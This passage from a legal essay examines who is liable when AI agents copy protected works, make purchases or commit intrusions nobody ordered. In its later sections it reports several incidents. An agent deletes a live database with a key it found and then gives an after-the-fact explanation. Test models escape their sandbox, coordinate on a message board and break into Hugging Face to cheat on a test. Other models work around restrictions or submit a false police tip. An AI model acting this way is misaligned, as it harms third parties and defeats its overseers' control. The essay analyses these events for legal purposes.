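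The consequences are milder than in copyright, because plaintiffs in American defamation cases generally have to prove fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown that the company was negligent. Section 230 does not protect AI companies from copyright claims, because it does not affect intellectual property law.

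### Is an automated choice the operator's choice?

Scalia's contrast suggests a simple argument about autonomy. A service that selects the content infringes directly, and an AI agent selects content, so the more the agent selects, the more of the output its operator has made. The operator resembles a copy shop in Case A, where the shop owner names the photograph, and Netflix in Case B, where the agent picks it.

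The best reply is that people at Netflix chose its films, whereas nobody at an AI company chose this photograph or even knew that it existed. *Cartoon Network* distinguished an employee who decides to make a copy from a machine that carries out a command, and an AI system is still a machine, however complicated it is. Masnick and Moody report in *Perplexity stories* that another appeals court, ruling on the federal hacking statute in August 2026, likewise held that an AI agent does not do the "accessing". A person does, though it can be hard to tell which person. If only human acts count, then the more a system decides, the fewer acts there are for which anyone could be directly liable.

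This reply defeats the simple argument, because a machine's choice does not become its owner's choice merely by being more elaborate. But it does not protect a company whose own staff decided in advance what the system would copy. MP3tunes was responsible for copying album covers even though no employee picked each one, because people at the company had built a service that fetched covers without a specific request.

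A developer's direct liability should therefore depend more on how specific the human decisions behind its system were than on how much the system decides. A company that designs an engine to find and restate news articles has made a fairly specific decision about whose work the engine will use. A company that offers a general-purpose agent has decided only that the agent may use the web, and may also have instructed it to prefer licensed pictures. The direct claim against the second company is much weaker, even though its agent is more autonomous.

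Courts would have to examine how different kinds of output came about, which could be laborious. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic has already complained that she cannot get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

Copyhype would go further and replace the button test with ordinary principles of causation. A court could then hold both the user and the company liable, and could consider which of them was able to prevent the copying more cheaply. The blog argues that the narrow test for direct infringement made sense only while secondary liability supplemented it. Even Scalia wrote that the test was meant to "channel the claims" and not to excuse anyone. Because *Cox* has weakened secondary liability, Copyhype wants courts to reconsider the test for direct infringement.

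Copyhype is right about how the test developed, but its solution has an awkward result. A developer that had never heard of the photographer could be liable without any fault, even though Cox was not liable when it knew that customers were infringing. Copyhype would accept the difference, because an internet provider transmits content indiscriminately while an AI company designs a system that produces it. That is a good reason to treat an answer engine differently from an internet provider, but it is less persuasive for a rare output that the developer had tried to prevent.

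Even if the system's choice counts as its operator's, the operator may not be the developer. The software company that built the shop owner's agent gave it a browser and permission to save files, while the developer's model picked the pictures. A court might find that the software company made the copies, or that it and the developer both did.

Contracts may also shift the cost afterwards. According to National Law Review, OpenAI's terms require business users to compensate it for losses from third-party claims arising from their use of its services. The photographer can still sue any infringer despite those terms, but a company that pays him may try to recover the money from its customer.

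### Models on the user's own machine

Suppose the shop owner downloads an image model and runs it on her laptop. Her laptop now makes the copy at her command, and the developer does not run the system. The volitional-conduct test identifies her as the maker much more clearly than when she uses a hosted service, even if she did not expect a protected picture. If a company runs the downloaded model for paying customers, that company becomes the operator, and the developer still does not run the system.

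A developer may still infringe directly by distributing a model that contains copies. The Munich and London courts reached opposite findings on this point. The Munich court reasoned that if a model can reproduce lyrics almost verbatim, it must contain them. On that view, publishing the model for download could amount to distributing the lyrics, whatever users do with it later. The London court found that Stability's model did not store the pictures used to train it, and the court had no evidence that the model had memorized any particular work. It therefore rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, since song lyrics are short and easy to compare with an output.

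Filters also affect what reaches the user. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge assumed that the company's models retained compressed copies of books, but noted that other software filtered what users of Claude received. The plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. A person who runs a downloaded model can usually leave such filters out.

Developers can also train the model itself not to recite its training text. Meta did this with its downloadable model Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the company's expert tried to extract passages from the plaintiffs' books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The developer of a downloadable model has to take such precautions before release, because it cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

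## Does a user who only sets a goal stay responsible?

In Case A, the shop owner orders a copy of a named photographer's picture, and she is responsible for that choice however cleverly the agent carries it out. When she gives the agent only a goal, the case against her depends more on what she wanted, knew or should have anticipated. Copyright is partly an exception, because innocent intent is no defense to direct infringement. But her state of mind matters for most crimes, and her carelessness matters for a negligence claim.

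### From purpose to carelessness

In Case B the shop owner asks for free pictures that will sell. If she hopes that the agent will take photographers' work, and keeps the request vague so that her chat history looks innocent, her purpose is the same as in Case A. The vague wording makes that purpose harder to prove but no less blameworthy. An e-mail to a colleague about saving on license fees could provide evidence of it.

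She may also repeat a request without wishing to infringe but knowing that infringement will result, because the agent's last batch of pictures carried photographers' watermarks. If she strongly suspects infringement and switches off a setting that lists where each picture came from, she is willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, and a court can treat her as if she knew. Merely neglecting to read the list would not be enough.

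Most users who get into trouble were probably just careless. The shop owner might pick a tool with a reputation for ignoring licenses. She might give it her passwords and a payment card when it needed only a folder for pictures, or let it publish overnight and never check the results. Such carelessness matters little in a copyright claim, which does not require fault, but it can decide the case if the agent damages someone's computer system or publishes a false accusation against a competitor.

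### What people ask for when they can stay vague

Some users have a motive for leaving the details to the AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the cheating. Each participant saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a one earned five extra cents.

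One group reported its own rolls. The others had to let a simple computer program report for them. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a one, report a six". Others chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The last group only set a goal, on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

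| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

This first study had 597 participants. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same.

The figure for goal-setting probably overstates the dishonesty, because the researchers counted every position on the dial except full accuracy as cheating. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the people in that group cheated as much as they could. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the dial's labels.

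The rolls were already fixed, so the program could raise profits only by misreporting the rolls. Anyone who turned the dial all the way to profit had good reason to know that it would do so. A court should likewise give little weight to a user's claim of not knowing the method if nobody could have reached the goal lawfully. The shop owner's request is different because the web has plenty of pictures that she may lawfully use for free. Her goal alone does not prove a bad purpose, though it would come closer if she had asked for a famous photographer's latest work for free.

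People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the results were less dramatic when participants did the same. When 390 participants wrote instructions for a language model and for a human assistant, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from the machine than from the human. In a second task, participants reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and they asked the machine for slightly more cheating than the human. The chance to stay vague therefore encouraged dishonesty more than delegating to a machine did.

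The human assistants and the machines differed much more in how they handled dishonest instructions. In the die-roll task, only 42% of the assistants carried out fully dishonest instructions, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. The study also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a user who replaces an employee with an agent may lose someone who would have objected, and should not assume that the software will refuse.

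Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against dishonesty. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own instructions, and for three of the four models it was the only warning that stopped most of the cheating. The researchers found this discouraging because a ban that must be written for a specific task and added to each user's instructions is much harder to apply widely than a general warning built into the system. But a single user who wants to obey the law could easily add one. The shop owner could have told her agent to use only pictures licensed for commercial use, and a court could count her failure to do so against her.

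In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A user who picks an agent because of its record of dishonesty has shown that she wants dishonest results, even if every instruction she later gives it is innocent.

### What a user can foresee

An honest user will object that nobody can predict which steps an agent will take. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a user's lawful goal, perhaps with the help of people it hires through a freelance website. The user did not intend a crime, the workers did not know they were helping with one, and the law does not recognize a guilty mind in software. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004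 for harm caused by machines that nobody controls well enough to be blamed for it.

The objection is strong against a charge that requires intent, but much weaker against a negligence claim. A person can be negligent without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen, as long as harm of that general kind was foreseeable. In Case B, the shop owner could not have known which photographer's work the agent would copy, but she could have foreseen that an agent looking for attractive pictures online would find some that belong to other people.

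Users can also foresee a risk more easily once it is known. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept may have been surprised, but the next person who gives an agent the same freedom has less excuse for being surprised. Experience with one's own agent counts for even more. If a shop owner changes nothing after a photographer complains about the first batch of pictures, she can hardly say she couldn't have foreseen the second.

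Krook proposes going beyond negligence by making users criminally liable for intent and recklessness, and strictly liable (liable even without fault) for risks that are common knowledge. He would also punish people who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards.

The law on animals offers some support for strict liability. Mukherjee and Chang compare AI systems with domestic animals and cite the American rule that an owner who knows, or has reason to know, that an animal is abnormally dangerous is liable for the harm it does, even if the owner was careful. But that rule depends on what the owner knew about the particular animal, and general knowledge that some animals are dangerous isn't enough. By analogy, strict liability would suit a user whose own agent had already broken into an account, but it would be harsh on a user who had only read that agents sometimes do this, especially if the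 user could be convicted of a crime.

Foreseeability counts least against the user in Case C, where the agent finds a stranger's password and enters a closed picture library. The shop owner did not know about the intrusion, so she is unlikely to be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. Whether she was negligent depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have done. If she gave the agent only a web browser and left its safeguards on, she probably did enough. A company with its own computer security staff would find it harder to explain why an agent could reach passwords it did not need.

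The shop owner can also point out that the developer could foresee the problem far better than she could, because it sees how its agent behaves for many customers. That does not excuse any carelessness of her own, but a court that divides damages by comparative fault may make the developer pay the larger share.

### Does clicking "approve" make the act the user's own?

Suppose the agent in Case B shows the shop owner each picture before publishing it, and she clicks "approve". If the screen shows the photographer's name and the words "all rights reserved", her click is almost equivalent to an order, and Case B becomes Case A. If it shows a line of code she cannot read, her click shows only that she had a chance to stop the publication.

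People give these approvals freely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are for harmless, routine commands. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session that included one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

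The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, it would be unrealistic to treat a user's fifty-first approval click as a considered decision. Approval of a whole plan is better evidence of what a user wanted, because users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

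Relying on such clicks risks creating a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its maker. Mukherjee and Chang expect this to happen more often as it becomes harder to separate what an AI system contributed from what its user did.

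The backup driver in Tempe, whom prosecutors charged after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, is a possible but imperfect example of a crumple zone, because the driver was supposed to watch the road and take over but was distracted by a streaming device. The crumple zone idea is a good reason not to blame people for failing to use control they had only in theory, but it does not excuse neglecting real control. To decide whether a user who approved an AI's action had real control, a court could look at what the screen showed, whether the user could understand it, and how many similar requests had come before.

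Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise better than someone who approves every request without much thought, so switching approvals off is not necessarily careless.

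The same study gives more reason for concern about difficult work. Among businesses that reach Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, but only 67% of those on highly complex tasks did. People therefore review less where the agent has more to decide. (The company used Claude to classify the tasks, and it could not see any review that customers carried out later.)

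Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automated check in place of the user's approval. This changes the argument about careless configuration, because the developer, rather than a user who never opens the settings, has removed the approval step. The developer's software now decides which actions go ahead. A user who also turns off the check is in a weaker position. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a plaintiff could cite that advice against a business that did not follow it.

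### Purchases and promises

Contract law is stricter with users than negligence law, because it can hold them to a deal that they neither saw nor could have predicted. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person's review. The Massachusetts version of the act, in the General Court's *Section 14*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

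The drafters regarded the program as a tool. They explain in their official commentary that the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own, and that the intention needed for a contract comes from the "programing and use of the machine". One example is a computer that orders goods when it receives certain inventory information. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

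*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer, describes a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs. The rule favors the seller, and in an ordinary case it should, because the seller sees only the order and cannot know what the buyer told the agent. The buyer's best defense is the general law of mistake, particularly if the order was so strange that the seller should have noticed the mistake.

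Proskauer also finds a weakness in the phrase about programming and use, which seems to assume that the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer might design a shopping agent to favor stores that have a deal with the developer. The firm doubts that a small bias would let the user shift responsibility for a purchase, but it thinks a serious conflict of interest might raise harder questions.

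Section 10 of the Act lets an individual cancel a purchase after making an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. An example is typing 1,000 instead of 100 into a store's automated order form that has no confirmation screen. The buyer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people may cancel purchases made by their own AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. However, Section 10 does not seem to apply when the buyer's own agent makes the error, and the buyer then has to rely on the law of mistake.

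These rules leave much for judges to work out. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarizes a paper by Bridget McCormack, who heads that arbitration organization, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines that weren't designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

A business can also be liable for what its software tells customers, even when the statement creates no contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

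In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the member found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

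The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it, without examining the chatbot's development or testing. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and an airline with evidence of careful testing might do better. But the decision does not support the idea that a business is less responsible for a statement because no employee wrote it.

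### Terms of service and indemnities

A user who has to pay for an agent's mistake will probably find it hard to recover the money from the developer because of the developer's terms of service. Proskauer reports that the terms for early AI-agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. They also required users to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its losses from claims arising from their use of the product. OpenAI's terms require the same of business customers.

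In 2023, major developers of generative AI began promising to protect customers against intellectual property claims over the systems' outputs, with exceptions. If the shop owner has such a promise and no exception applies, the developer may have to cover the photographer's claim against her in Case B. A promise limited to intellectual property would not cover a mistaken order for dog food or the library's claim over the intrusion in Case C.

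These terms divide losses between the parties who agreed to them. The photographer did not agree to them, so he can still sue either the shop owner or the developer. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the person who gave it can pay. A developer that owes a million dollars because of a small shop's agent will not recover much of it from the shop.

Moffatt, by contrast, was Air Canada's customer, so the airline's terms might have mattered. Air Canada relied on them but did not give the Civil Resolution Tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and the tribunal held that the airline had not proved a contractual defense.

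Even between the parties, a court may refuse to enforce a term that was hidden too well on a website or is unconscionable (grossly unfair). The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a company cannot use its terms to remove the right to cancel under section 10. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict developers' use of waivers more broadly. A term the photographer never accepted may still help him as evidence. If the shop owner agreed to check her agent's work before publishing it and never did, he can use that promise to show she knew checking was necessary.

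## Who answers when an agent does what nobody asked?

In Case C, the shop owner's agent finds a stranger's login details and uses them to enter a closed picture library. A person who did that on purpose would be committing a crime. But the shop owner, the software company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model may all have been unaware of what the agent was doing. Many crimes, and some civil claims, require proof that a particular person knew or intended something, and nobody can charge or sue the agent instead.

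### An intrusion that nobody intended

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. The picture library could prove most of this from its server records, which would show when the agent entered, whose account it used and which pictures it copied. Intent would be harder to prove, because the shop owner asked for pictures and went to bed, and the software company's staff had never heard of the library. The developer knew even less about the job than the staff did.

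Other offenses in the act cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly or without fault, but they too require intentional access. A victim who sues under the act must prove that the defendant violated it, so the lack of intent would defeat the library's civil claim as well as a prosecution.

Just Security explains that most criminal statutes require only that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, even if they did not know it was unlawful. If the agent had asked the shop owner for permission to use login details it had found, and she had agreed, her ignorance of hacking law would not be a defense.

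No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion, according to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. An appeals court came close on August 5, 2026, when it ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's agents had broken the statute by covertly entering customers' Amazon accounts. But those agents were acting for the customers. Under that ruling, it is a person who "accesses" a computer, so a court in Case C would have to decide which person accessed the computer before considering what that person intended.

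A prosecutor might instead argue that the developer knew a crime was practically certain to happen. The law often treats people who know that their act is practically certain to have a consequence as if they had wanted it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks may be practically certain that one of them will break into a computer system. But it does not know when or where, and in the case about guns and Mexican cartels the U.S. Supreme Court refused to infer participation in particular crimes from that kind of general knowledge. That case was about aiding other people's crimes, but a court would probably be just as reluctant to convict a company of hacking because of a statistical forecast.

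Charging the company instead of its employees does not solve the problem. American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within his or her authority. Both systems need a human with a guilty mind, as Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* considers a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when its human traders are unavailable. If that agent manipulated the market overnight, a prosecutor might find no employee whose intent could count as the firm's.

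Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in an interview with Bloomberg that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He is right about offenses that require intent, such as those in the hacking statute. The warning would go too far if it covered every kind of claim, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent.

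### The deleted database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is its founder's account of an incident in April 2026. PocketOS had given Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine job in a test version of its system. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

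The volume held the live database as well as its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that the company later recovered all the data.

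This is the closest real counterpart to Case C, because the user, the deployer and the developer were three different companies, and the agent used a key that nobody had given it for the job. But the key belonged to PocketOS and Railway's system accepted it, so the hacking statute is a poor fit even apart from intent.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands that it said it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it is true. The rule is better evidence, because Crane says it was consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own. As quoted, though, the rule covered commands in a program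 for managing code, not the deletion of a storage volume. A human programmer would have understood the point of the rule, but Cursor's lawyers could argue that nobody had forbidden the deletion.

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not work, and Railway for carrying out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. His own company had left the key in a file the agent could reach, but he says he would never have stored it there if he had known how much the key could do. He also says Railway offered no way to limit a key to certain operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. The route the agent used had no such delay, but Railway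 has since added it.

Each of the four companies could therefore have prevented the loss, but none intended it, so a rule that requires intent would excuse them all. The rental businesses, however, had dealt only with PocketOS. Toward them, PocketOS was in much the same position as Air Canada, which had to answer for its chatbot's reply although no employee had written it. The agent's autonomy matters more when PocketOS tries to pass its losses on to Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Whether it can do so depends mostly on its contracts and on who was careless.

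### When the developer is also the user

OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Because OpenAI was both developer and user, the case cannot show how a court would divide responsibility between the two, though it does show how hard it can be to find intent inside a single company.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had been measuring how well several models could hack. To test their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that stop customers from using its products for high-risk hacking. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they reached it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days earlier, had attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent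 system. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is fair with respect to the target. But OpenAI had asked the models to hack, though only into test software, and they attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. A court applying Yao's test of ordinary means and ends could therefore treat the intrusion as a bad version of Case B. It belongs with Case C only because nobody had asked for an attack on another company.

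OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behavior. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high score. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, such cheating became more common and the training reinforced it. A developer that rewards cheating should expect more of it, but OpenAI did not know at the time what it was rewarding.

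One of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked key was "arguably unauthorized," then noted that the goal was still a solution. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A third then posted "GO," with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. If a human employee had written these notes, a prosecutor would use them to prove what the employee knew. They do not show what anyone at OpenAI knew at the time, because the company found them later by going back through its records.

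Some employees did have warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to agents but decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

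This is good evidence of carelessness, and possibly of recklessness. It is weaker evidence of intent because, by OpenAI's account, the warnings were about agents getting around OpenAI's own controls. If a prosecutor has to find one employee who knew enough, a company is harder to convict when its teams do not share what they have seen.

California has sued OpenAI on grounds that do not require intent to hack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawsuit, filed on November 16, 2026, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. The state seeks an order against unfair practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Alabama is investigating OpenAI and Sam Altman under its own consumer protection laws (Alabama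 Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and poor oversight, and missed signs that agents were already misusing other companies' resources. Smalley writes that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That record would make it difficult for OpenAI to call another escape unforeseeable. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

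The two sides even disagree about who discovered the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its published account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. The dispute matters for a claim about poor monitoring but would not matter for one that requires intent, because in both versions nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion while it was happening.

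Anthropic has reported similar events. In late July, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm analysis by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026). They ask whether the hacking statute could apply to either company. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

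In one of these cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where the police system marked it as spam. False-reporting offenses generally require the person to know that the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew there was a report. The police complained instead that the company had taken two months to detect and report the tip. A court could judge that complaint without deciding what the model "knew", because it concerns what people at Anthropic did or failed to do.

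### Treating the agent like an employee or a dog

Lawyers have proposed several ways to hold someone responsible for an agent's conduct. The most familiar is to treat the agent like an employee. If a human OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company test, OpenAI would probably have had to pay damages, even if it had supervised that person carefully.

The comparison assumes that an agent is enough like an employee for the same rule to apply. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* recounts Weil's objection that AI models are neither people nor employees. A court that cared mainly about the reasons for the rule might not be persuaded, because a company that profits from work it delegates can bear the risk of that work whether a person or a program does it.

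A deeper objection, raised by the Institute for Law & AI, is that an employer is liable "only when the employee has committed a tort" (a civil wrong). An employee who enters the library with a stolen password breaks a legal duty, but an agent has none to break. A court could ask whether an employer would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing. The Institute is wary of that fiction because it may hide important differences between people and AI systems, and would prefer rules that let courts reason about AI systems in their own right. The objection would disappear if a legislature gave agents legal duties.

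The act must also fall within the job. The agent's act in Case C may meet this requirement, because employers sometimes have to pay even when an employee used a forbidden method to do assigned work, and the agent entered the library to get the pictures that the shop owner wanted.

Even if a court accepted all this, it would still have to decide whose employee the agent was. The shop owner gave it the task, the software company chose its tools, and the developer trained the model that used the password. Courts face a similar problem when an agency sends a temporary worker to another firm, and they often look at who controlled the work. The answer is easy for the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI filled every role. For the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS might have to pay the rental businesses under this analogy, but the analogy would not settle whether PocketOS could recover anything from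 Cursor or Anthropic.

Criminal law has an older rule, called the innocent-agent rule, for people who act through someone or something that cannot be guilty. If a man orders his dog to attack a neighbor, the law treats the attack as his. This rule suits AI better than the employment rule does, because it does not require the dog to have done anything wrong itself. A shop owner who told her AI agent to get into the library with a stolen password could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

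But the rule applies only if a person had a guilty mind, because all it does is connect that person's intention to an act that something else carried out. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* gives the example of a bank-robbing bot whose owner is guilty if he knew what it was going to do. OpenAI did not know, so the rule does not apply to it. Nobody is responsible under this rule in Case C.

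### Objective standards in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people behind an AI program to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant actually thought. Their premise is that AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so a rule that depends on intention could make the use of AI immune from liability.

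They propose that when a rule requires intent, the law should presume the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a rule requires a human defendant to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they propose that the law instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Stricter duties would stay as they are. A company that uses AI to manage clients' money would still owe them the highest standard of care, because nobody should be able to lower their own duty by replacing a person with a program.

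Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law protects people who lacked intent. Someone who criticizes a politician can escape liability for an honest mistake because people who feared a lawsuit over every error would say less. They argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to lose and will not say less for fear of a lawsuit.

The argument is convincing for civil claims, where a careless company that has to pay for the library's losses can insure itself and nobody goes to prison. It is much weaker for crimes. Unlike the program, the human defendant needs protection, and under the second rule could be guilty of hacking because of a badly configured agent. American courts generally do not allow criminal punishment without some personal blameworthiness, as Mondaq notes. Developers can also be frightened in a way programs cannot, and one that feared prosecution for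 every intrusion might stop its agents from doing useful security work.

In Case C, their approach could hold everyone involved responsible. They compare a designer to the maker of a defective product and would require a company that hosts a program to make it reasonably safe. They would hold users responsible "when the risks of using the technology are realized", much as a person answers for what a human agent does on his or her behalf. That last principle sounds close to liability without fault, but most of their examples concern reasonable care. If the shop owner took every sensible precaution, she would still have to pay under liability without fault, but not under a reasonable-care standard.

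Ayres and Balkin address the supply chain when they discuss false accusations by chatbots. In their example, one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, and each company's duty depends on its role. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not settle how much of the library's loss each company should bear.

### Inferring intent from conduct

*Operational Agency* would keep the old legal categories and give courts a way to collect evidence for them. It recommends that a court examine how the AI system behaves and how its makers built it:

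- Did the system pursue a goal persistently? The answer stands in for intent.
- Did it predict the results of its actions? The answer stands in for foresight.
- What safeguards did it have? The answer stands in for the standard of care.

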